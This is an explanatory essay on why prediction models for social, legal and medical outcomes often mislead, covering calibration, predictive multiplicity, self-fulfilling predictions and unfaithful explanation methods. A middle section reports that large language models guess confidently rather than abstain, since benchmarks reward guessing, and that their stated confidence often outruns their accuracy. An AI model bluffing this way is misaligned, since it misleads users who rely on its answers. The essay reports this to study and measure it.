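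A boy called Charles in the study had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then made him work upstairs, and his grades recovered. This happened years after the age 9 survey, the last one the model could use, so no question in that survey could have captured it. In other cases, the information existed but the survey did not capture it. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school while her mother was in trouble. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. At age 9 she had described herself as "not very close" to her mother. That was the lowest answer available, and it did not convey that the two physically fought and that her mother sometimes threw her out.

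These are explanations after the fact, and many other children presumably played games in basements without failing. The interviews didn't produce a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Adding variables reduces the noise but leaves fewer similar people to learn from, so bias or variance may rise. Even if each of the 12,942 variables were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

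### Later attempts

Six outcomes is a small sample, and others might be easier to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including height (about 0.6) and household income (0.53).

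They also measured "skill", a weather-forecasting term for how much a forecast improves on a simple rule, such as assuming tomorrow will be like today. Their simple rule was a regression on one variable, and the median improvement in R² over it was 0.01. The improvement was larger for height, where the simple model used only sex, but adding the child's height at 9 produced a two-variable model that nearly matched the winner.

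Cantrell and colleagues had data on only 2,121 families, so a shortage of cases could explain part of this. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that tested this possibility with records on about 6 million people. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. The best model built on government registers identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of its predictions that someone would have a child were correct. Training it on more than about 100,000 people improved it little. The best model built on a survey, trained on outcomes for fewer than 1,000 people, identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of its predictions that someone would have a child were correct. When the researchers compared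 the two models on the same people, the survey model had the smaller error. Its main advantage was that it used people's answers about whether they planned to have a child.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated couples whose plans were fully known and left conception, miscarriage and failed contraception to chance, at rates taken from medical research. Even a model with perfect knowledge of age, partnership and plans would miss between 1% and 17% of the people who had a child, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real model missed 34%. Biological chance therefore explains some of the misses but probably not most of them. The rest could come from missing information, imperfect methods or other chance events, such as a couple breaking up.

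Newer methods may narrow the gap. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany and used it to predict the next event in a person's life. It predicted the type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. This is a real advance in predicting timing, though some of the events are easy to predict, such as the end of military service, which nearly always follows its start. In the Dutch competition, however, an LLM trained on life histories did slightly worse than decision trees.

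### Why hurricanes are easier

Over the same period, AI has made hurricane forecasts clearly better. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry compared that model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6 and found that the model predicted storm paths better, by up to 30% at five days.

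The same physics governs every storm, instruments measure the atmosphere constantly, and forecasters learn within days whether they were right. The family study involved visits to each household every few years and predictions six years ahead. Cantrell and colleagues point out that many social services predict only weeks or months ahead, so these services may have an easier task. But an agency must apply patterns from past years to future ones, whereas Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children of the same age at the same time.

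### How accurate criminal risk tools are

Courts' risk tools do only moderately better than guessing. The AUCs for pretrial tools run from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, a second review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. Few studies report calibration, and most count new arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes. Courts also see outcomes only for the people they release.

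The same tool can have an AUC of 0.66 and an R² of 0.06, although the AUC sounds more impressive. Suppose that half of all defendants have a 10% chance of reoffending, the other half have a 30% chance, and a tool gives everyone the correct figure. Its bias and variance are zero. If 100 people from each half are released, 40 reoffend and 160 do not, which makes 6,400 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. The reoffender has the higher score in 2,700 pairs and the same score in 3,000. Counting ties as half, the AUC is (2,700 + 1,500)/6,400, or 0.66. Predicting the 20% average for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.16, and the tool gives 0.15, so its R² is 0.06.

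The low R² in the Fragile Families Challenge therefore doesn't prove that the predictions were useless. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying* explains that R² is also hard to compare between yes-or-no outcomes because some are much rarer than others. Eviction, for example, affected 6% of the training families and layoffs 21%. The invented tool separates people whose risk differs by a factor of three. But a judge who jails everyone in the riskier half will jail seven people who would not have reoffended for every three who would, and the tool would need new information to change that ratio.

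### What a 30% risk means for one person

A 30% risk of missing a court date describes a group of people with the same recorded characteristics, and each person belongs to many groups. Suppose that 30% of 22-year-olds with one previous arrest miss court, but the rate is 20% among the 60% who have a job and 45% among the rest. For someone in this group who has a job, a model that ignores employment predicts a 30% risk, while a model that includes it predicts 20%. Both models are well calibrated. The second is more informative, but a third model that included housing might put the same person's risk at 35%.

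A defendant who asks "what is my real risk?" gets an answer that depends on which variables the developer had data on. With thousands of variables, few people exactly match anyone else in the data, so the answer also depends on how the model measures similarity between people.

This leads to predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give different results for the same person. Two models that make yes-or-no predictions might each be right about 85% of people. They disagree about a person only when one is right and the other is wrong, so they never disagree if both are wrong about the same 15% of people, but they disagree about 30% (15% + 15%) if they are wrong about entirely different people. In that worst case, 300 of every 1,000 applicants would have gotten a different result if the agency had bought the other model, and the accuracy figures give no reason to prefer either.

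Real models usually make many of the same mistakes, as the similar entries in the Challenge suggest, but they can still disagree considerably. In the Dutch competition, the best register model missed 36% of the people who had a child, but only 21% were missed by all of the top five models. So for 15% of the people who had a child, at least one of the other four models was right where the best one was wrong. Some of this disagreement may be due to teams choosing different thresholds. Combining the models didn't improve the results, so nobody had a reliable way to tell which model was right for a given person.

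### Predictions that change their own outcome

A risk score may well change a patient's treatment, whereas a forecast doesn't change a hurricane's course. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. In past records, patients with fast-growing tumours died sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for such patients and the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy had helped these patients most, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

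To see what happens to the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| Hospital's policy | Six-month survivors, slow-growing | Six-month survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.65 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises because the patients it ranked lowest now do even worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

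Calibration would change, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group of patients, only 20% of whom survived. But a helpful model also worsens calibration. If doctors successfully treat everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have heart attacks than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple setting, a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one and now uses the model to decide whom to treat. If the model is well calibrated both before and after that change, it has made no difference to anybody's outcome, because either the treatment stayed the same or it changed only for people on whom it had no effect.

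Retraining can hide the harm. A new model trained on data from after the change would predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and that prediction would be accurate as long as nobody treats them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, which excludes people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Their survival rate then falls. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

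A prediction can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right, even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which a prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction of death was right, but the death isn't evidence for it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving such outcomes less weight in training and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. That would help only where enough doctors had done so.

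### Risk and benefit

The radiotherapy hospital predicted who would live longest, but it needed to know whom the treatment would help. Suppose treatment reduces one patient's risk of death from 60% to 58% and another's from 20% to 10%. A ranking by risk puts the first patient ahead, although the second gains five times as much. Risk is sometimes a reasonable stand-in for benefit. For example, people at high risk of heart disease generally gain more from cholesterol-lowering drugs than people at low risk do. But someone has to check this for each treatment, and an AUC doesn't measure whether patients at higher risk benefit more.

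Predicting how much a patient will benefit from a treatment is harder, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without it. Researchers have to compare similar people who did and did not receive the treatment, ideally in a randomised trial, and estimate the difference for each kind of patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model improves care by giving it to a randomly chosen group of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Such a trial measures the effect of the model in use, including how clinicians respond to its score.

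### The case against predicting individuals, and the reply

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan combine several of these problems into a general objection to "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about the person on that basis. They argue that it fails by the standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise to meet. Social outcomes are hard to predict, the label often differs from what the agency cares about, and a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A proper system of appeals would also use up much of the money that automation saves. Wang and colleagues examined eight consequential uses, including criminal risk assessment, and found that their objections applied to all eight and that redesigning the systems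 would not easily resolve those objections.

Defenders of a tool with a poor AUC usually reply that somebody has to decide anyway. A judge setting bail is also making a prediction, and usually nobody measures how accurate such predictions are. The formula for squared error applies to human predictions too, and a judge can't foresee that a defendant will be bereaved next year any more than a model can. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an estimate by Rambachan that at least 20% of judges in one set of bail cases made systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. A poor AUC is no reason to reject a tool if it makes fewer mistakes than the judge.

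This reply is strong for bail, where the law may require a judgement about risk, but it still needs evidence for the particular tool, and comparisons with judges have had mixed results. People can also know things that reduce the noise, as Charles's mother did once she noticed where he was doing his schoolwork. The reply is weaker when an agency could avoid predicting, for example by offering a cheap service to everyone who asks. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) want agencies to consider whether to build a tool before asking how.

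The comparison should also include a simple model, alongside the judge and the most elaborate model. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to test complex models against both simple ones and experts, and to ask whether any gain justifies the work of building, testing and understanding them. In their competition, a four-variable regression would have given an agency most of the accuracy of the winning entries, and a caseworker could have checked it by hand.

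## When a model's stated confidence is wrong

A tool that beats judges or simple formulas on average can still be wrong about a particular case, so its user needs to know how far to trust each output. A surgeon who operates when the stated risk of cancer is at least 10% relies on that figure being about right. If only 3% of women with a stated risk of 10% have cancer, the surgeon operates on about 32 women without cancer for each woman with it, instead of the intended maximum of nine.

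### Two measures of calibration

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, and stating 50% for every case scores 0.25. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins, such as 70–79% and 80–89%. In each bin b, it compares the average stated probability p̄ with the share of cases ȳ that had the outcome, then averages the gaps, giving bins with more cases more weight:

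ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Suppose a model gives 100 patients an 80% risk and 60 of them have the outcome. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.80 − 0.60, or 0.20. The Brier score is (60 × 0.2² + 40 × 0.8²)/100 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would get by stating 50% for everyone. If the model had stated 60%, the ECE would be zero and the Brier score 0.24.

If an event has a true chance q and the model states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating never improves the expected score. By contrast, a model can get a perfect ECE of zero by giving every patient the hospital's average risk, which doesn't distinguish between patients. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 100 patients get an 80% risk and 60 of them have the outcome, while another 100 get a 70% risk and 90 of them have it. With separate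 bins, both groups are off by 20 percentage points and the ECE is 0.20. In one wide bin, the average stated risk and the share with the outcome are both 75%, so the ECE is zero.

### Calibration in a second hospital

ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, ranked women well but understated how many had cancer. Moving a well-calibrated model to another hospital can also make its stated risks wrong while its ranking stays good. In the four-site test of Epic's second sepsis model, sepsis affected 6.4% of encounters in Oregon and 1.8% at MetroHealth. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in Oregon, and that septic patients look the same at both sites, as do patients without sepsis. By Bayes' rule, the odds of sepsis at any given score would then be about 0.27 times as high at MetroHealth as in Oregon, which is the ratio of the two base rates' odds. Patients given a stated risk of 30% at MetroHealth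 would have an actual risk of 10%, and those given 50% would have an actual risk of 21%. The order of the patients wouldn't change, so the AUC would stay the same.

### Temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Chuan Guo and colleagues, 2017) documented this and recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling. For a yes-or-no question, the network computes a raw score z, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of "yes". Temperature scaling divides every z by the same number T and converts the results back into probabilities. The developer chooses the T that makes the observed outcomes most likely in cases kept out of training, then applies it to all new cases. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 50%.

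If the 100 patients given an 80% risk were the only held-out cases, T would be 3.4. A risk of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 3.4 gives 0.41, which converts back to a risk of 60%. The same T lowers 95% to 70% and raises 20% to 40%, though the second change may well be a mistake, since none of the held-out patients had a low score.

Temperature scaling also can't correct the miscalibration caused by moving the model from Oregon to MetroHealth, because it always leaves a predicted probability of 50% unchanged. Correcting it requires adding a constant to z, and MetroHealth would have to estimate that constant from its own records.

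### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. For a model that assigns probabilities to several diagnoses, a common version works like this:

1. Take n past cases, not used in training, whose diagnosis is known.
2. Give each case a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis.
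3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, that is the 90th.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose misfit score would be no higher than that.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives a patient a 70% probability of pneumonia, 20% of heart failure and 10% of a clot, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. When it gives a patient a 95% probability of pneumonia, the list contains only pneumonia.

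If α is the error rate the user accepts, the guarantee is

P(the list contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α.

This works if the new patient comes from the same source as the 99, because the new misfit score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and so has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. It holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model will produce long lists.

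It does require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Dataset shift breaks this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. Suppose that 90% of patients have common illnesses, for which the lists are right 95% of the time, and 10% have rare ones, for which they are right only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. At a referral hospital where half the patients have rare illnesses, coverage would be 70%. The lists would look much the same as before, so staff would discover the drop only by following up their patients.

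### Why LLMs guess

LLMs sometimes produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors partly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If many of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The researchers prove, for a simplified setting, that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training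 text has no errors. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be useless at predicting text.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a developer who wants a high score should prefer a model that guesses. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the average score only when the chance of being right exceeds t, by the same calculation that sets a treatment threshold. At t = 75% the penalty is 3 points, and the 20% guess loses 2.2 points on average.

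Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded when told the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy under ordinary grading, which would discourage developers who compete on accuracy from using it. When the questions stated the penalty, the same technique raised the scores.

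Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can reward a model for sounding sure.

Developers have greatly reduced guessing in some newer models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including refusals. Two Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on an older set of questions, but the change in questions is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

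Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly (79%) and has the highest net score (67), which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore gets about 12% wrong, more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. The Gemini 4 models' net scores are no higher than 64, which implies that they answer at most about two-thirds correctly.

Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. A model that got 60% right with a 4% hallucination rate would be wrong on 1.6% of questions. If each error deducted 9 points, as it would at a 90% threshold, that model would score about 46 and Fable about −29, unless a warning about the penalty made Fable abstain more.

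### How stated confidence compares with accuracy

A user can also ask an LLM for the probability that its answer is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which can't be answered without having seen a particular object or place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was badly overconfident, although it was one of Google's newer models. The Brier score also improves when a model is right more often, so these differences aren't due to calibration alone.

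Stated confidence was much less reliable on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state its probability of solving each. They then had it try to solve them. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained.

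| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. The ECE was 0.51 and the Brier score 0.35. But the AUC was 0.71, so a mathematician could still have used the probabilities to decide what to try first. Part of the overconfidence probably comes from the design, because a model that picks the problems it rates most highly will pick many that it has overrated. Temperature scaling couldn't correct the probabilities, because it never moves one from above 50% to below it.

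Sometimes a model's stated confidence doesn't even rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on one narrow task, identifying which answer a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. A hospital can't assume that a model whose stated confidence is useful on exam questions will also be a useful guide on discharge summaries.

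### Why fluent wording is a poor signal

Most users never ask a model for a confidence score and instead judge an answer by how it sounds. This works to some extent with people, because someone who is making up a date will often hesitate. But an LLM can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all three were wrong, though the believable title and year in each answer made it look researched.

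Long answers are also more likely to contain a mistake. If a treatment plan contains twelve statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twelve are right is only 54%. The plan may read equally well throughout, so the doctor can't tell from the wording which statement is weak. Asking the same question again can help, as it would have with the birthday, but not if the model makes the same mistake every time.

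### Forecasting world events

LLMs have become much better at giving probabilities for public events, such as elections and economic figures. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best LLM, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). A forecaster who stated 64% for events with a true chance of 50% would score about 0.02 worse, on average, than one who stated 50%.

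By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences between the sets of questions. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The human baseline also depends heavily on a few questions. *The copier line* points out that the superforecasters' overall score gives their 57 resolved questions from prediction markets the same weight as their 521 questions generated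 from databases.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids an old baseline by having ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means equal performance.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
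|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The summer result, published on December 1, 2026, was nearly a tie, although four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The bots are mostly specialised systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

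This success may not carry over to decisions about patients or defendants. Systems can search the news for information about public events, and the outcomes forecast in these contests are soon known. Alexander also lists conditional forecasts as an open challenge, for example how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A doctor needs that kind of forecast to choose a treatment.

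## Why a model's reasons are hard to recover

A doctor who can't tell from a stated probability whether to trust a prediction might ask why the model made it. If the reason is a letter in the corner of an X-ray, the doctor can ignore the prediction. The FDA's condition about independent review assumes that software can supply such reasons. Often it can't, or the displayed reasons come from a second program and don't match what the model computed.

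### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Burrell (2016) gives three reasons a model can be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret, the people it affects may lack the training to read it, or its computation may be too large for anyone to follow.

COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts and parole boards use, is the standard example of secrecy. It draws on criminal records and a 137-item questionnaire, and its developer treats the weights as a trade secret. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis with a COMPAS score in the file, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how it was calculated. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court let judges keep considering the scores, as long as they received written warnings and did not let the score determine the sentence. Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes a New York prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez,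 who lost a parole hearing despite an almost spotless prison record. He found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, but without the weights he could not prove how much it had raised his score.

Publishing the weights would have helped Rodríguez, but not everyone can interpret them. In a logistic regression, a weight of 0.7 on a yes-or-no factor means that the factor roughly doubles the odds of the outcome. A statistician sees this at once, but a defendant may need an expert witness to explain it.

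A neural network can be opaque even to the people who built it. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and passes on a number. These steps are simple enough to do with a calculator, but a network that reads X-rays may have millions of weights, and each pixel affects the score through many paths. Zech and colleagues had every weight of their pneumonia network, and they still had to run experiments to find out how much it depended on recognising the hospital.

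### What feature attribution computes

The usual response is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has made its prediction. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. A popular method called SHAP uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members.

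Let v(S) be the prediction when the model knows only the features in the set S. If there are n features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the prediction when the features in S are already known. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. A feature's credit is therefore the amount it adds, averaged over all the orders in which the model could learn the features.

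Suppose a patient has diabetes (A) and low blood pressure (B). The model's predicted risk of readmission is 10% when it knows neither fact, 30% when it knows only A, 20% when it knows only B, and 60% when it knows both. There are two possible orders, so each has a weight of one half:

φ_A = ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30

φ_B = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20

The two credits add up to 50 points, the gap between 10% and 60%. Diabetes alone adds 20 points and low blood pressure alone adds 10. The other 20 appear only when the patient has both, and the formula splits them equally between the two conditions.

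Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a comparison population and averages the resulting predictions. Calling a feature "unknown" therefore means that its value is drawn from the comparison population. The figures above are for a comparison population in which no one has diabetes or low blood pressure. The next table uses the same model and patient and changes only how many of the comparison patients have diabetes.

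| Comparison patients with diabetes | Their average predicted risk | Credit for diabetes | Credit for low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30 | 20 |
| Half | 20% | 15 | 25 |
| All | 30% | 0 | 30 |

In a diabetes clinic, the patient's diabetes gets no credit because everyone else there has it too. Each row is correct, but each explains why the patient's risk is higher than that of a different group. A doctor who sees only "low blood pressure: +30" could easily conclude that diabetes has no effect on the prediction, but the model would predict 20% instead of 60% if this patient didn't have diabetes.

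Closely related features also make a model's reasons hard to recover. If two blood pressure readings carry almost the same information, one version of a model may rely mainly on the first and an equally accurate version on the second. A ranking of features must then either change between versions or be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two readings unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this for feature rankings in general, and the program Lean has checked the proof. A hospital that retrains its model every year could therefore see the listed reasons change for the same patient while the model's accuracy stayed the same.

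### LIME, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations

LIME approximates a complicated model near one case. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the most similar copies most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they depend on how much the copies differ from the original record. For instance, very low and very high potassium are both dangerous, so a model's predicted risk might be U-shaped. For a patient with low potassium, LIME would show that more potassium lowers the risk if the copies stay close to the patient's level, but it might show almost no effect if they cover the whole range.

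For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours the pixels that matter most to the score. The simplest kind shows the gradient, meaning how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Guided Backprop discards negative values while it works backwards through the network, and GradCAM uses one of the network's last layers to calculate the importance of larger regions. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Even a perfect map shows only which parts of the image affect the score, so a radiologist who sees a bright patch over the lung can't tell from the map whether the model responded to fluid or to a chest tube.

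A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the decision. If the hospital flags patients above 50%, the patient in the example would not have been flagged without diabetes, because the prediction would have been 20%. The patient would also not have been flagged without low blood pressure, because the prediction would have been 30%. Both statements are true of the model, and anyone with access can check them by changing the input and running it again. But a program that displays only the diabetes explanation may lead users to think blood pressure didn't matter. The program also needs rules to exclude useless answers, such as being ten years younger.

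### Tests of faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. To test it, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recalculated the saliency maps. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as faithful maps should when a network loses what it learned. Maps from Guided Backprop, and from Guided Backprop combined with GradCAM, stayed the same however much of the network was random.

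After several rounds of randomization, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, although its pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The method multiplies the gradient by the image, so shapes in the image appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, so the networks could memorise the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. An edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps.

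*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the images. In tests on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and produced visibly different maps for trained and random networks. The method may therefore be better than the first tests suggested. Judging a map by whether it looks sensible is still unreliable, though, because an edge detector can pass that test too.

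Other kinds of explanation have the same weakness. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several types of method have similarly produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and to test it against alternatives.

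Explanation methods also contradict each other. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem, and 84% of the data scientists they interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) had encountered it in their daily work. Some disagreement is harmless because the methods answer different questions, but a user who sees two conflicting explanations has little basis for choosing between them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would make the data scientists' work easier, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

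### Why attributions can be no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more damaging result about SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods give features credits that add up to the difference between the prediction and the comparison average. When a model only adds up separate effects, both also give each feature the credit it would get on its own. The theorem covers every method with these two properties when the model is a flexible type, such as a neural network.

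It concerns questions about what the model would do if one input changed a little. Would the prediction go up or down, for example, or would it change at all? Suppose a user answers such a question by looking only at the credits. Treating the answer as a test with its own sensitivity and specificity, measured on whichever models are hardest for it, Bilodeau and colleagues show that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

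Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches that limit.

The potassium model shows why. If potassium is its only input, the Shapley credit is the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. Suppose the average is 20%, and two patients, one with low potassium and one with high, both have a predicted risk of 30%. Both get a credit of +10 percentage points for potassium. Raising potassium would lower the first patient's predicted risk and raise the second's, but the credit doesn't distinguish the two cases. The proof generalises this by showing that, for any model, someone can construct another that behaves the same near the patient but differently for distant cases, so that the credit takes any value they choose.

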